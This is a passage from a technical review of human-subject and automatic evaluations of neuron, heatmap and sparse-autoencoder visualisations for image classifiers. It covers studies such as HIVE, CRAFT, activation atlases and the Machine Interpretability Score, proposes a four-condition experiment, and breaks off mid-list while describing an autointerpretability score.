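Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are two of the six heatmap methods in the 2021 study. For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM improved scores by about 21 points. This makes sense, since heatmaps that repeatedly highlight the snow reveal that the model relies on it. Heatmaps helped less with the leaves, where SmoothGrad's gain was statistically significant but Grad-CAM's was not. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

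Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when people need to know "what" as well as "where", such as which property of the foxes' ears the classifier relies on. In support, they found that the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike for the foxes than in the other scenarios. But the three scenarios differ in many other ways that could explain the result, and the results for CRAFT count somewhat against this hypothesis. CRAFT's pictures show the "what", yet people who saw them scored no better on the foxes than people given no explanation. The pictures may have been too coarse to show the relevant difference, or something else may have made the fox scenario hard.

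CRAFT comes closest to showing whether maps add anything to pictures of a neuron group. Adding the maps raised scores by about 10 points for huskies and wolves and by 1.5 for leaves, and made almost no difference for foxes. So maps can help people who already have good pictures. But no one saw the groups' maps without the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether maps would help when the pictures are unclear. Grad-CAM heatmaps alone did nearly as well as CRAFT's pictures on the huskies and wolves, which is encouraging, but they explain the classifier's answer, not a neuron group.

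The 2021 study also gives a reason to be cautious about tests without people. Researchers often use a heatmap's faithfulness as a stand-in for its quality. They measure faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels and seeing how far the classifier's score falls. In that study, faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps helped people.

### Believing wrong answers

A person who uses an explanation to check a classifier needs to reject its wrong answers as well as accept its right ones. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 people in 19 studies of 50 each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation rather than what they knew about birds.

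Of the four explanation methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to small patches from the training photographs.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
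| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a system even when it is wrong. The figures don't quite establish that, because no group judged the predictions without an explanation. The researchers left out such a group because, with the class names hidden, it would have had no basis for judging. But people with no basis for judging might also lean towards "correct" because they expect computers to be right. The last column does show that the explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

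The main task was harder to pass just by agreeing with what was shown. Participants saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird photographs, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Averaging the two results would hide how little the heatmaps helped when the classifier was wrong, which is when people need to catch a mistake.

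*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* on the grounds that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. This is a fair criticism of the ratings, but it applies less to the choice between four predictions. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did prove unstable, falling on average from 3.8 to 3.5 (3 means "fair" and 4 means "good") after they learned how they had scored.

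### Recent work with neuron and SAE displays

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have people look for a model's errors using neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and those studies are small. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a display that ranks features by how often the model is wrong when they are active. Five PhD students each spent 30 minutes using it to explore a news article classifier, and they generally found the rankings helpful. But the display showed only snippets of the articles, so when a feature had a high error rate, the students could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong label. The researchers collected opinions but did not measure how many errors the students found or explained, and the model classified text rather than images.

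For image models, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which graduate students marked the concepts they thought a model should not rely on. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that all four practitioners preferred a new tool for finding groups of errors over its predecessor. That tool doesn't display neurons, and the practitioners' preference doesn't measure how many errors they found.

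Researchers often test a visualisation by doing the task themselves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* took seven ImageNet classes for which others had already reported misleading cues, found the corresponding features and switched them off. This reduced the network's reliance on the cues with little loss of accuracy. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that such human inspection doesn't scale, and automates the search. Its method found that a network associates graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds, as earlier work had. These results are good signs that features can expose real errors, but they don't show whether an ordinary user would spot those errors. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), cites several calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can test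 and to become more useful in practice.

### A proposed study with four conditions

None of these studies tests the activation map separately for neuron groups whose feature image is unclear. Nobody appears to have run such a study, but one could show the same neuron groups to four sets of people, as follows.

| Condition | Photographs | Feature image | Activation maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither picture | Yes | No | No |
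| Feature image only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Map only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone has to see the same photographs because each activation map is made for a particular photograph. If people in the first condition saw no photographs, those with maps might do better only because the photographs helped them. The photographs should also cover the whole range in which the group of neurons is active. If people saw only the nine that activate the group most strongly, those might explain it so well that neither the feature image nor the activation map would help further.

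The researchers would also need to know which feature images are unclear. A separate panel could look at each feature image alone and try to match it to the right set of photographs. If the panel does no better than chance, the image counts as unclear. The panel needs to be separate because an unlucky run of answers in the main study could otherwise make an image seem unclear.

Participants would then do three tasks, with no maps on the test images:

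- **Locating the feature.** They click where they expect the group to respond in a new photograph, much as in the clicking task that Colin and colleagues used in 2026. Researchers can score the click against the group's own activation map, which the computer knows exactly, and need not estimate the location with another method.
- **Predicting the effect of an edit.** They see two edited copies of a photograph and choose the one that lowers the group's response more. Some edits would remove an object. Others would change only the colour or only the shape of the same object, so that knowing where the group responds isn't enough.
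- **Finding a planted error.** They study the groups that contribute most to one label and say what wrongly triggers it, first in their own words and then from a list of options.

People in the map-only condition have an advantage on the first task because they learn from the same kind of map that determines the score, so the other two tasks are better evidence of understanding. For half of the planted flaws, the trigger should appear in some of the photographs, and for the other half it should appear in none. Maps can't reveal a trigger that is absent from the photographs, so an advantage for feature images in the second half would show that they can do something maps can't. Some of the networks should contain no planted flaw, because *HIVE* suggests that people may find a convincing story even where there is none.

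### Controls

As a control, additional participants should see maps and feature images from a different neuron group, because people in the forced-choice task scored as high as 60% even with uninformative images.

The researchers should choose neuron groups at random for the first two tasks, since groups that look good in a demonstration may not be typical. For the planted errors, they need to fix a selection rule in advance, such as taking the ten groups that contribute most to the label. If they picked groups because they knew the trigger was there, they would have already located it for the participants, which is the hard part of the task.

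The photographs in each comparison should come from the same category, so that people can't answer just by recognising a type of object. If the task compares two edits of a photograph, the edits should cover similar areas and affect equally prominent things, because people in the occlusion study could do fairly well by choosing the version that left the main object visible.

Participants should rate their confidence after each answer, before they learn whether it was right. A picture that raises confidence equally for right and wrong answers could do harm even if accuracy stayed the same.

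Both experts and lay people should take part. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between them in the forced-choice task, but this may vary by task. When Fel and colleagues tested *CRAFT*, they asked people to spot the odd one out among five image crops. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70.2% of the time, and the 37 other volunteers 61.1%. Knowing how classifiers tend to go wrong might matter even more for finding a planted error.

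Each person should see only one condition, so that what they learn from a map can't carry over. Earlier studies with this design used between 30 and 100 people per condition. The occlusion study gives a rough idea of how many would be enough. Its margins imply that individual scores varied with a standard deviation of about 14 points with feature images and 11 without. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points is

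$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{d^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of people per condition and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. For a difference of 7 points, this gives about 50 people, or 67 with a correction for making three comparisons. A difference of 5 points would take about 100. Testing whether the map is worth more with the feature image than without it takes twice as many people for an effect of the same size. More participants don't make up for too few neuron groups, though, because results in earlier studies varied greatly from neuron to neuron.

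### What would count as success

The central comparison is between "map only" and "neither picture" for neuron groups with unclear feature images. Maps help for these groups if people with maps do better than people with neither picture by a margin the researchers chose in advance, and also do better than people with maps from the wrong group. The improvement should appear when people predict edits or find planted errors, not only when they click.

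The table shows how three different outcomes might look in the edit task. The percentages are invented.

| Outcome | Neither | Map from wrong group | Feature image only | Map only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps help by themselves | 60% | 60% | 61% | 70% | 71% |
| Maps help only alongside the feature image | 60% | 60% | 61% | 61% | 70% |
| Any highlighting helps | 60% | 69% | 61% | 70% | 71% |

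If maps improved clicking but not the other two tasks, people would have learned where a group responds but not what it responds to. That could be enough for some jobs, such as noticing that a classifier uses the background, but not for the foxes.

If maps made no detectable difference, the researchers would need to check how large a benefit they could have missed. An estimated benefit of 1 point with a margin of error of 2 points would rule out a 5-point benefit, but a margin of 6 points would not.

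## How many visualisations are too many?

An activation map that helps people understand one neuron group may not help when it appears beside hundreds of others. Nobody appears to have measured how many neuron visualisations a person can use at once. The closest experiments tested lists of named concepts, explanations of a game-playing program and a model of apartment prices. In the experiment on named concepts, people given 32 concepts took far longer than people given eight and were no more accurate.

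### From 103,488 numbers to six groups

GoogLeNet's layer 4d responds to one photograph with 103,488 numbers. To show all of them, a display would need 528 activation maps, plus a feature image for each neuron, or 1,056 pictures. With six groups it needs 12. Behind those 12 pictures are six maps of 196 numbers each and six recipes of 528 weights each:

$$6\times196+6\times528=1{,}176+3{,}168=4{,}344.$$

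This is about 4% of the original total. The viewer doesn't see most of it, because each recipe of 528 weights appears as a single feature image. If that image is unclear, the viewer can rely only on the map, unless the display adds example images.

Layer 4d is also only one of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks. Going by the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, these blocks have 5,488 output neurons in total and produce about 1.2 million numbers for each photograph. Six groups per block would still make 54 groups.

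*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that even a few hundred neurons can overwhelm users, and that understanding all the neurons with only a slight effect on the output would take hours. It proposes grouping neurons to keep displays "human scale". It notes that any grouping loses information, but researchers can choose what to preserve, including whatever would change the network's output. These are the judgements of experienced designers, who did not test how many neurons or groups people could handle.

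Their estimate of hours is plausible. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers judged sparse autoencoder features from a language model with the help of software, averaging between 40 and 55 seconds per judgement. At that pace, one person would need six to eight hours for the 528 neurons in layer 4d, and 180 to 250 hours for the 16,384 features in the autoencoder.

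### More pictures of one neuron, or more neurons

In the forced-choice task, people did much better with nine photographs on each side than with one. This doesn't conflict with the warning about overwhelming displays, because all the photographs were evidence about the same neuron, and each one could help rule out a wrong guess.

Each extra neuron gives the viewer something else to interpret, and it may also matter in combination with the others. Six groups form 15 pairs, 32 groups form 496, and 528 neurons form 139,128. Few people would try to go through every pair, but anyone who wants to know how a network reached a decision has to consider some combinations.

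Showing more photographs per neuron leaves less space for other neurons. Nine photographs for each of 32 neurons would make 288 photographs, so a designer who wants people to understand each neuron well may have to show fewer neurons.

### Choosing from 32 concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people recruited online. The explanations were weighted lists of concepts, or things that might appear in a photograph. In one example, a bed added 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom", and a coffee table subtracted 1.5. Participants marked which concepts were present, and the interface calculated a score for each of four types of scene. They then chose the type they thought the network had predicted. Another group saw only ten example photographs for each type of scene, without any concepts.

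| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 seconds | 27.5 seconds | 46.2 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Share of present concepts that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | Not applicable |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time partly because people had to judge every concept. Each additional concept added about 1.2 seconds, whether the list grew from 8 to 16 concepts or from 16 to 32. But people also missed a larger share of the concepts on longer lists.

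For the concept lists, the researchers calculated each prediction from the concepts people had marked, choosing the scene with the highest score. They had picked photographs for which perfect marking would give the right answer, so all the errors came from people misjudging which concepts were present. The additional concepts may have made little difference because their weights were small. In the bedroom example, which had 37 concepts, the last few changed the score by only 0.1 each.

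Accuracy varied a lot from person to person and each group had about 31 people, so the margin of error on the difference between 8 and 32 concepts is roughly 11 points. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example photographs is also well within the margin of error.

The researchers also asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and told them how many of the network's predictions each would account for. Most people (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. That limit is based on people's preferences, since nobody did the task with more than 32 concepts. The accuracy results give no reason to use more than eight. The researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer explanation than these participants.

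These concepts were familiar words, and it is easier to check a photograph for a bed than for a pattern seen only in a strange feature image. People may therefore be comfortable with fewer neuron pictures than concepts. But users of a neuron display can skip pictures, whereas these participants had to answer for every concept.

### Two explanations of the same decision

People can also have trouble combining different kinds of explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted what it would attack, then saw its choice and an explanation.

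One group saw saliency maps showing what had influenced the program. Another saw bars that divided its expected score into six types of reward, such as points for damaging an enemy fort. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. A single decision could involve 24 bars, each with five saliency maps, for a total of 120 maps.

At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations predicted least accurately and people who saw neither predicted most accurately. This is weak evidence of harm, because if the groups had ranked in random order, the same pattern would have appeared at three or more decisions about 10% of the time.

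The timing results are more convincing. Anderson and colleagues found that, at every decision, showing maps and bars together added more time than the sum of what each added alone, which fits the idea that people also needed time to work out how the two related. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. One participant called the combination "confusing all around".

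But only the group with both explanations described the program's overall strategy significantly better than the group with neither. At one decision, everyone who had seen only the bars made the wrong prediction. They seemed to need the maps to realise how much its own health affected the program's decisions. A display can therefore be too much for a quick prediction and still help someone understand the system.

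Neither explanation was a neuron visualisation, but a feature image and an activation map also give different information about the same thing, and viewers have to combine them. This is a reason to measure time as well as accuracy when comparing a map alone with a map plus a feature image.

### Overlooking an unusual case

Information about how a model works can also distract people from the case in front of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some people saw how the model calculated its price, including the amount it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the price. The model's prices were the same for everyone.

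The test included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's calculation corrected this price less than people who couldn't. But in the two experiments that tested how well people could predict the model's price for ordinary apartments, those who saw a simple calculation did best. As with neurons, predicting a model's response was different from catching its mistakes.

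In the experiment where the difference disappeared, people had estimated every price before they learned about the model. In the last experiment, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those people, the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the calculation and those who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice the odd apartment because the extra information overloaded them. It may have distracted them instead, since the calculation in the last experiment used only two factors, and the number of factors had not strongly affected how well people caught mistakes in earlier experiments. The number of factors did seem to matter for ordinary apartments, where people who saw a calculation with eight factors made the least accurate estimates.

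If the same thing happens with neuron displays, even six icons might distract viewers from something obvious in the photograph, such as an unusual object. Showing the photograph first and asking the viewer what might have misled the network could help prevent this. The researchers suggest something similar for decision aids, and also propose hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. They had not tested either idea as a complete design.

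### Showing what matters most

The displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* rank neurons by their estimated effect on a class and show only the top few.

Showing only the neurons that contribute most keeps the display relevant to a particular decision, but it can hide much of the evidence. Suppose that ten neurons in layer 4d add 2 points each to a score, and the other 518 add 0.1 each. The top ten contribute 20 points and the rest contribute 51.8, so showing only the top ten would leave out 72% of the total. In Sharma's work on aircraft, switching off a single feature never changed the classifier's answer, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

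The ranking is also only as accurate as the estimate it is based on. The article acknowledges doubts about such methods but expresses more confidence in estimates between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to a weighted sum.

A ranking of individual neurons can miss those that back each other up. Suppose a network recognises a dog if it detects either an ear or a snout, and a photograph shows both. Removing only the neurons that detect ears, or only those that detect snouts, changes nothing, so both groups look unimportant, even though removing them together changes the network's answer.

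Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) address this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* by looking for two kinds of smallest possible concept sets. The first kind is enough to preserve the network's answer when everything else is removed. In the dog example, the ear and the snout are each enough alone. Removing the second kind changes the answer, and in the dog example this set contains both the ear and the snout. For some photographs of ships, the concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the classification.

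The method produces short explanations, and the researchers report that a few cover most of the images they studied. But a viewer who sees only one sufficient set may not realise others exist. Trying every combination also becomes impractical as the number of groups grows, since six groups have 64 combinations and 32 have more than four billion. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original answer. Their concepts are named in advance, so the method would need some adaptation for unnamed neuron groups.

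### Grouping and overview maps

Grouping neurons shortens a display without keeping only the strongest ones, but it hides differences within each group. For example, GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors might become one ear group. If researchers recalculate six groups for every photograph, someone who looks at ten photographs has 60 groups to learn. A fixed set, like the sixteen groups shown for CoinRun, takes less effort to learn over time, but may fit any one image less well.

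*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also tries to make groups in earlier layers combine neatly into groups in later ones. If one neuron supports different later groups at different positions, the method tries to put those responses into separate earlier groups. This could make a display of several layers easier to follow, but the designers were not confident it was the best approach.

An activation atlas summarises a layer's responses to a large collection of images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the layer's activity at one random position in each. Software arranged these records on a flat map, with similar activity close together. The paper then divided the map into a grid and synthesised a feature image for the average activity in each cell. In the atlas for layer 4c, one region shows animal heads, followed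 by fur, then legs, then sand and water.

The article calls the result "a bit overwhelming at first glance". The interactive version shows more detail as the viewer zooms in, and can fade or remove everything that contributes little to a chosen class. For "fireboat", the filtered atlas of layer 4d shows windows, cranes and water.

The filtered atlases also helped the researchers find mistakes. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they saw a feature that resembled both a shark's mouth and the stitching on a baseball. Adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark. They tested ten such additions, each on 1,000 photographs, and the network switched to the intended wrong label about two times in five. This is good evidence that the atlas can help people form correct ideas about a network, but it comes from the atlas's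 designers, who note that not every comparison revealed such a weakness.

Averaging can hide important details, and a flat map can't show how features combine. The atlas also omits anything missing from the sampled photographs. Atlases of two networks are hard to compare because similar features appear in different places.

The most serious limitation of an atlas here is that it consists of feature images. If these are unreadable, as they were for most of the CoinRun network, the atlas will probably be unreadable too. It has no activation maps to use instead, because each record comes from a single position in a different photograph. Example patches could replace the feature images, but readers again wouldn't know which part of a patch matters.

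### Details on demand

Another approach is to start with a simple overview and show more only when the user asks. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for exploring neural networks at Facebook, whose designers took this approach after finding an early version visually overwhelming. That version showed a separate block of activations for every operation in the network, and some networks had close to a hundred operations.

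In the final version, users first see a diagram of the network. Clicking part of it opens a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each example or set of examples. Darker circles mean stronger responses, and users can sort the neurons by how strongly they respond to a class. This design was practical because engineers were often interested in only a few parts of a network.

Kahng and colleagues developed the tool with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists, then held one-hour sessions with three staff members who used it on their own text classifiers. One noticed that some neurons never responded and decided to change the training settings. Another found that some words produced weaker responses than expected. These examples are encouraging, but nobody compared the tool with a simpler one or measured whether the staff found more faults with it. The tool also showed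 circles instead of feature images, and text instead of photographs.

Anderson and colleagues also recommend explanations on demand, because people needed help with some decisions and not others. But users then have to know when to ask. Someone who feels sure that a network recognises wolves by their ears has little reason to open the map that covers the snow. A display could reduce this risk by always listing the groups with the largest effects, even when their pictures are closed.

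### Leaving out unclear groups

Removing every group with an unclear feature image would save space and avoid the risk that viewers invent meanings for images they can't read. If those groups rarely affected the network's decisions, the visualisation would lose little important information.

In the CoinRun network, this filter would have removed everything beyond the first layer, including the saw group, which helped the network avoid saws. Researchers had understood that group without a readable feature image.

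Filtering out unrecognisable feature images could also remove neurons with a known role. When the 2017 method produced feature images for ResNet-50's classes, the network recognised only 21% of them. A filter that kept only those images would have removed 79% of the output neurons, although each one represents a known class and directly determines the network's answer. With images from a newer method, the filter would have kept far more neurons. Its results would therefore have depended largely on how researchers made the images.

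The table gives an invented example. Six groups add to a classifier's score for "wolf" on one photograph, and the display has room for four.

| Group, judged from its map | Feature image | Points added to "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Unclear | 2.4 |
| Ears | Clear | 1.0 |
| Muzzle | Clear | 0.9 |
| Fur | Clear | 0.7 |
| Trees | Unclear | 0.6 |
| Eyes | Clear | 0.4 |

The four clear groups account for 3.0 of the 6.0 points, or 50%, while the four groups with the largest effects account for 5.0 points, or 83%. Someone who sees only the clear groups would conclude that the classifier recognises wolves by their bodies, and could not tell from the display that the most important group is missing.

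Some recent tools do filter by how well a neuron matches a familiar idea. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, present a dashboard that compares neurons with a list of named concepts. It measures the association $s_{ij}$ between neuron $i$ and concept $j$, and also how specific that association is:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_c s_{ic}}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the neuron's associations with every concept on the list, so a neuron associated equally with two concepts scores at most 0.5 for either. By default, the dashboard shows only statistically significant results. In a network that predicted outcomes for emergency patients from their records, fewer than 1% of the 4,608 neurons qualified, or at most 46.

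That is a manageable number, but neither measure shows whether a neuron affects the network's predictions. The default view leaves out any neuron that matches nothing on the list, even if that neuron is important. Knauer and colleagues did not test the dashboard with users.

Filtering by clarity may also leave far too many features. In the *DECODE* study, the three researchers each judged between 85 and 106 features by hand, and software extended their judgements to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of the 16,384 features were classed as well explained. Keeping only those would still have left more than 7,000 for that one layer.

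The study also suggests that any such filter wrongly rejects some features and wrongly passes others. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. Results based on each researcher's judgements recovered only 55% to 75% of the features labelled as well explained in the reference set. A filter based on automatic scores recovered 84%, but it also passed 58% of the features with no coherent pattern. The reference set reflects one person's judgement, and the features came from text, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a filter would work on pictures.

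First impressions caused some of the trouble. One researcher read a suggested description, "missing", found few examples that fitted it and marked the feature's explanations as inadequate. After looking more closely, the researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and relabelled the feature as well explained. A filter based on the first judgement would have removed a feature that made sense.

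A better compromise is to hide the unclear feature image but keep the group. The display can rank groups by their effect, use example images for those without a readable feature image, and keep their activation maps available. It can also show the visible groups' share of the total effect, which was 83% in the wolf example. Hilton and colleagues' display for CoinRun already did some of this.

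## Can automatic scores replace human judges?

Automatic scores can replace human judges for some tasks, such as ranking thousands of neurons by how well people would do on the forced-choice task. They are a much poorer guide to whether someone could use a neuron's activation map. Most measure how similar a neuron's example images look, or how easily a language model can name what the images share. A feature can score badly on both even if people can see where it responds.

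Researchers want automatic scores mainly because experiments with people are expensive. The 2023 study of nine networks covered 767 neurons and cost at least $12,000. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the preprint of their 2024 paper, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that testing more than 70 million neurons from 835 networks in the same way would cost over a billion dollars. To help others develop a cheaper method, Zimmermann and colleagues had published people's responses from the 2023 study, with their confidence and reaction times.

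### Software as the participant

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at automatic scoring in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Their software did the forced-choice task by picking the test photograph that most resembled one of the neuron's nine strongest example images. It measured resemblance with LPIPS, which compares how two images activate the layers of an image classifier. The software's choices matched people's fairly well for neurons in the early layers of ResNet-50, but not in later layers. The best agreement was only 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

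The Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced a year later, uses DreamSim, a newer similarity model designed to match human perception. It also uses the weak reference images, as a person would. Let $q^+$ be the test photograph that excites the neuron and $q^-$ the one that doesn't, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strong and weak reference images. The software works out $s(q,E)$, the average similarity between a test photograph and a set of references, for all four combinations. The probability that it answers correctly is then

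$$p=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[\bigl(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\bigr)-\bigl(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. A neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test photographs. The table gives invented similarities for one pair.

| | Strong references | Weak references |
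|---|---|---|
| Photograph that excites the neuron | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Other photograph | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first photograph is 0.3 closer to the strong references than to the weak ones, and the second is 0.1 closer to the weak ones, so the number in square brackets is 0.4. The preprint gives $\alpha$ as 0.16. The software probably divides by $\alpha$, because multiplying by such a small number would keep every score near 50%. Dividing 0.4 by 0.16 gives 2.5, so $p$ is 92%.

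The formula also rewards answering by elimination. If the strong references were equally similar to both photographs, the weak references would still contribute 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and $p$ would be 65%. Colin and colleagues found this weakness in the human task, and a score that imitates the task has it too.

### How well the score predicts people's answers

For individual neurons, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results. The highest achievable correlation was about 0.82, because each human result averages only about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. The researchers fitted only one number, $\alpha$, to the human data, using 5% of the neurons, so there was little room for overfitting.

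The correlation between averages for whole networks was 0.98 across 14 conditions. There were more conditions than networks because the 2023 study had tested two of its nine networks in several settings. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because people scored about 80% on all nine networks in the ordinary task, so much of the variation that the score reproduces probably comes from the other settings.

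A stronger test used the score to predict how well people would do. From the neurons that people had not yet seen in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The average score of the high-scoring neurons was 0.99 in both networks, while that of the low-scoring ones was 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 people then did the task, they did significantly better on the high-scoring neurons than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring neurons.

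This is good evidence that software can predict how people will do on the original task. But the task uses whole photographs and averages the neuron's response over all positions. A neuron could score 0.99 even if nobody could say which part of the photograph it responds to.

### What the score found across 835 networks

The average score for a network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The best neurons scored about 0.95 in most networks, so the differences between networks came mainly from the worst ones. Some networks had a separate cluster of neurons scoring just above 0.5, which suggests that people could hardly predict them. Wider layers tended to score higher, which is consistent with the superposition hypothesis.

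More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6. The same pattern appeared within a single network during training. A ResNet-50's score rose to about 0.93 after its first pass through the training photographs, then slowly declined over the next 99 passes while its accuracy improved.

Even before training, the network's neurons scored well above chance. A neuron that combines pixels at random can still respond consistently to, say, bright images, so the photographs at each extreme of its range would look alike. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a neuron has learned anything useful or that the network relies on it.

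### How alike the example images look

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, don't imitate the forced-choice task. They crop each example image to the part that affected the neuron, then use a separate network, usually DINOv2, to turn each crop into a list of numbers $v_i$ that represents its content. The neuron's clarity is the average similarity between every pair of its $n$ crops:

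$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

Here, cos is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. To measure polysemanticity, software sorts the crops into two clusters and adds up the lists in each to get $V_1$ and $V_2$:

$$\text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos(V_1,V_2).$$

Suppose a neuron's ten crops show six cats and four cars. If crops of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and crops of different kinds 0.1, the neuron's clarity is 0.43 and its polysemanticity is 0.88. Another neuron might respond to ten loosely related things, with a similarity of 0.43 between every pair. It would have the same clarity, but splitting its crops into groups of six and four would give a polysemanticity of only 0.22. Polysemanticity can therefore be used to distinguish a neuron that mixes two patterns from one that is vague throughout.

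To check these measures, the researchers recruited more than 218 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the clarity study, people chose the clearer of two sets of ten crops and rated how easy it was to see what a set had in common. In the polysemanticity study, they looked at 20 crops and said whether they saw no theme, one, two, or three or more. The measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

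The checks for careless answers may have made the automatic measures seem to match human judgement more closely. In the polysemanticity study, the researchers discarded 23 of 108 sets of results because people did badly on control questions. They had built those questions from the neurons that their own clarity measure rated highest, so people who disagreed with the measure were more likely to fail.

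A more important limitation is that people gave opinions about the crops rather than making predictions. In earlier experiments, how well people felt they understood feature images was a poor guide to how well they could use them. Dreyer and colleagues also acknowledge that the clarity score is low for an abstract feature whose examples seem unrelated "at first glance". A person might see the connection after a minute, or after seeing the activation maps, but the score would stay the same.

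Clarity and the Machine Interpretability Score also seem to give conflicting results about the effect of training. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more thoroughly trained ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the ordinary one, whereas the Machine Interpretability Score fell as training went on. This may be because Dreyer and colleagues looked only at the layer before the classification step, while the Machine Interpretability Score covered nearly every layer. But they also found that longer training on a small set of classes made neurons less clear.

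*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures to evaluate image classifiers that base each decision on a set of features. One measures how visually varied the evidence for a feature is, and another how similar the highlighted parts of different images are. A third tests whether a few features can support the classifier's answers. The researchers found trade-offs between such properties and concluded that no single measure is enough.

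### Predicting the activation map from a description

Another kind of score comes from research on language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces it to an OpenAI method in which GPT-4 describes what a feature responds to and then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high score.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this to images in 2026. They call the result the autointerpretability score, and calculate it in five steps:

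1. They train a sparse autoencoder on a vision network's activity at each position of the image.
2. They divide each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model called LLaVA describes the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 patches.
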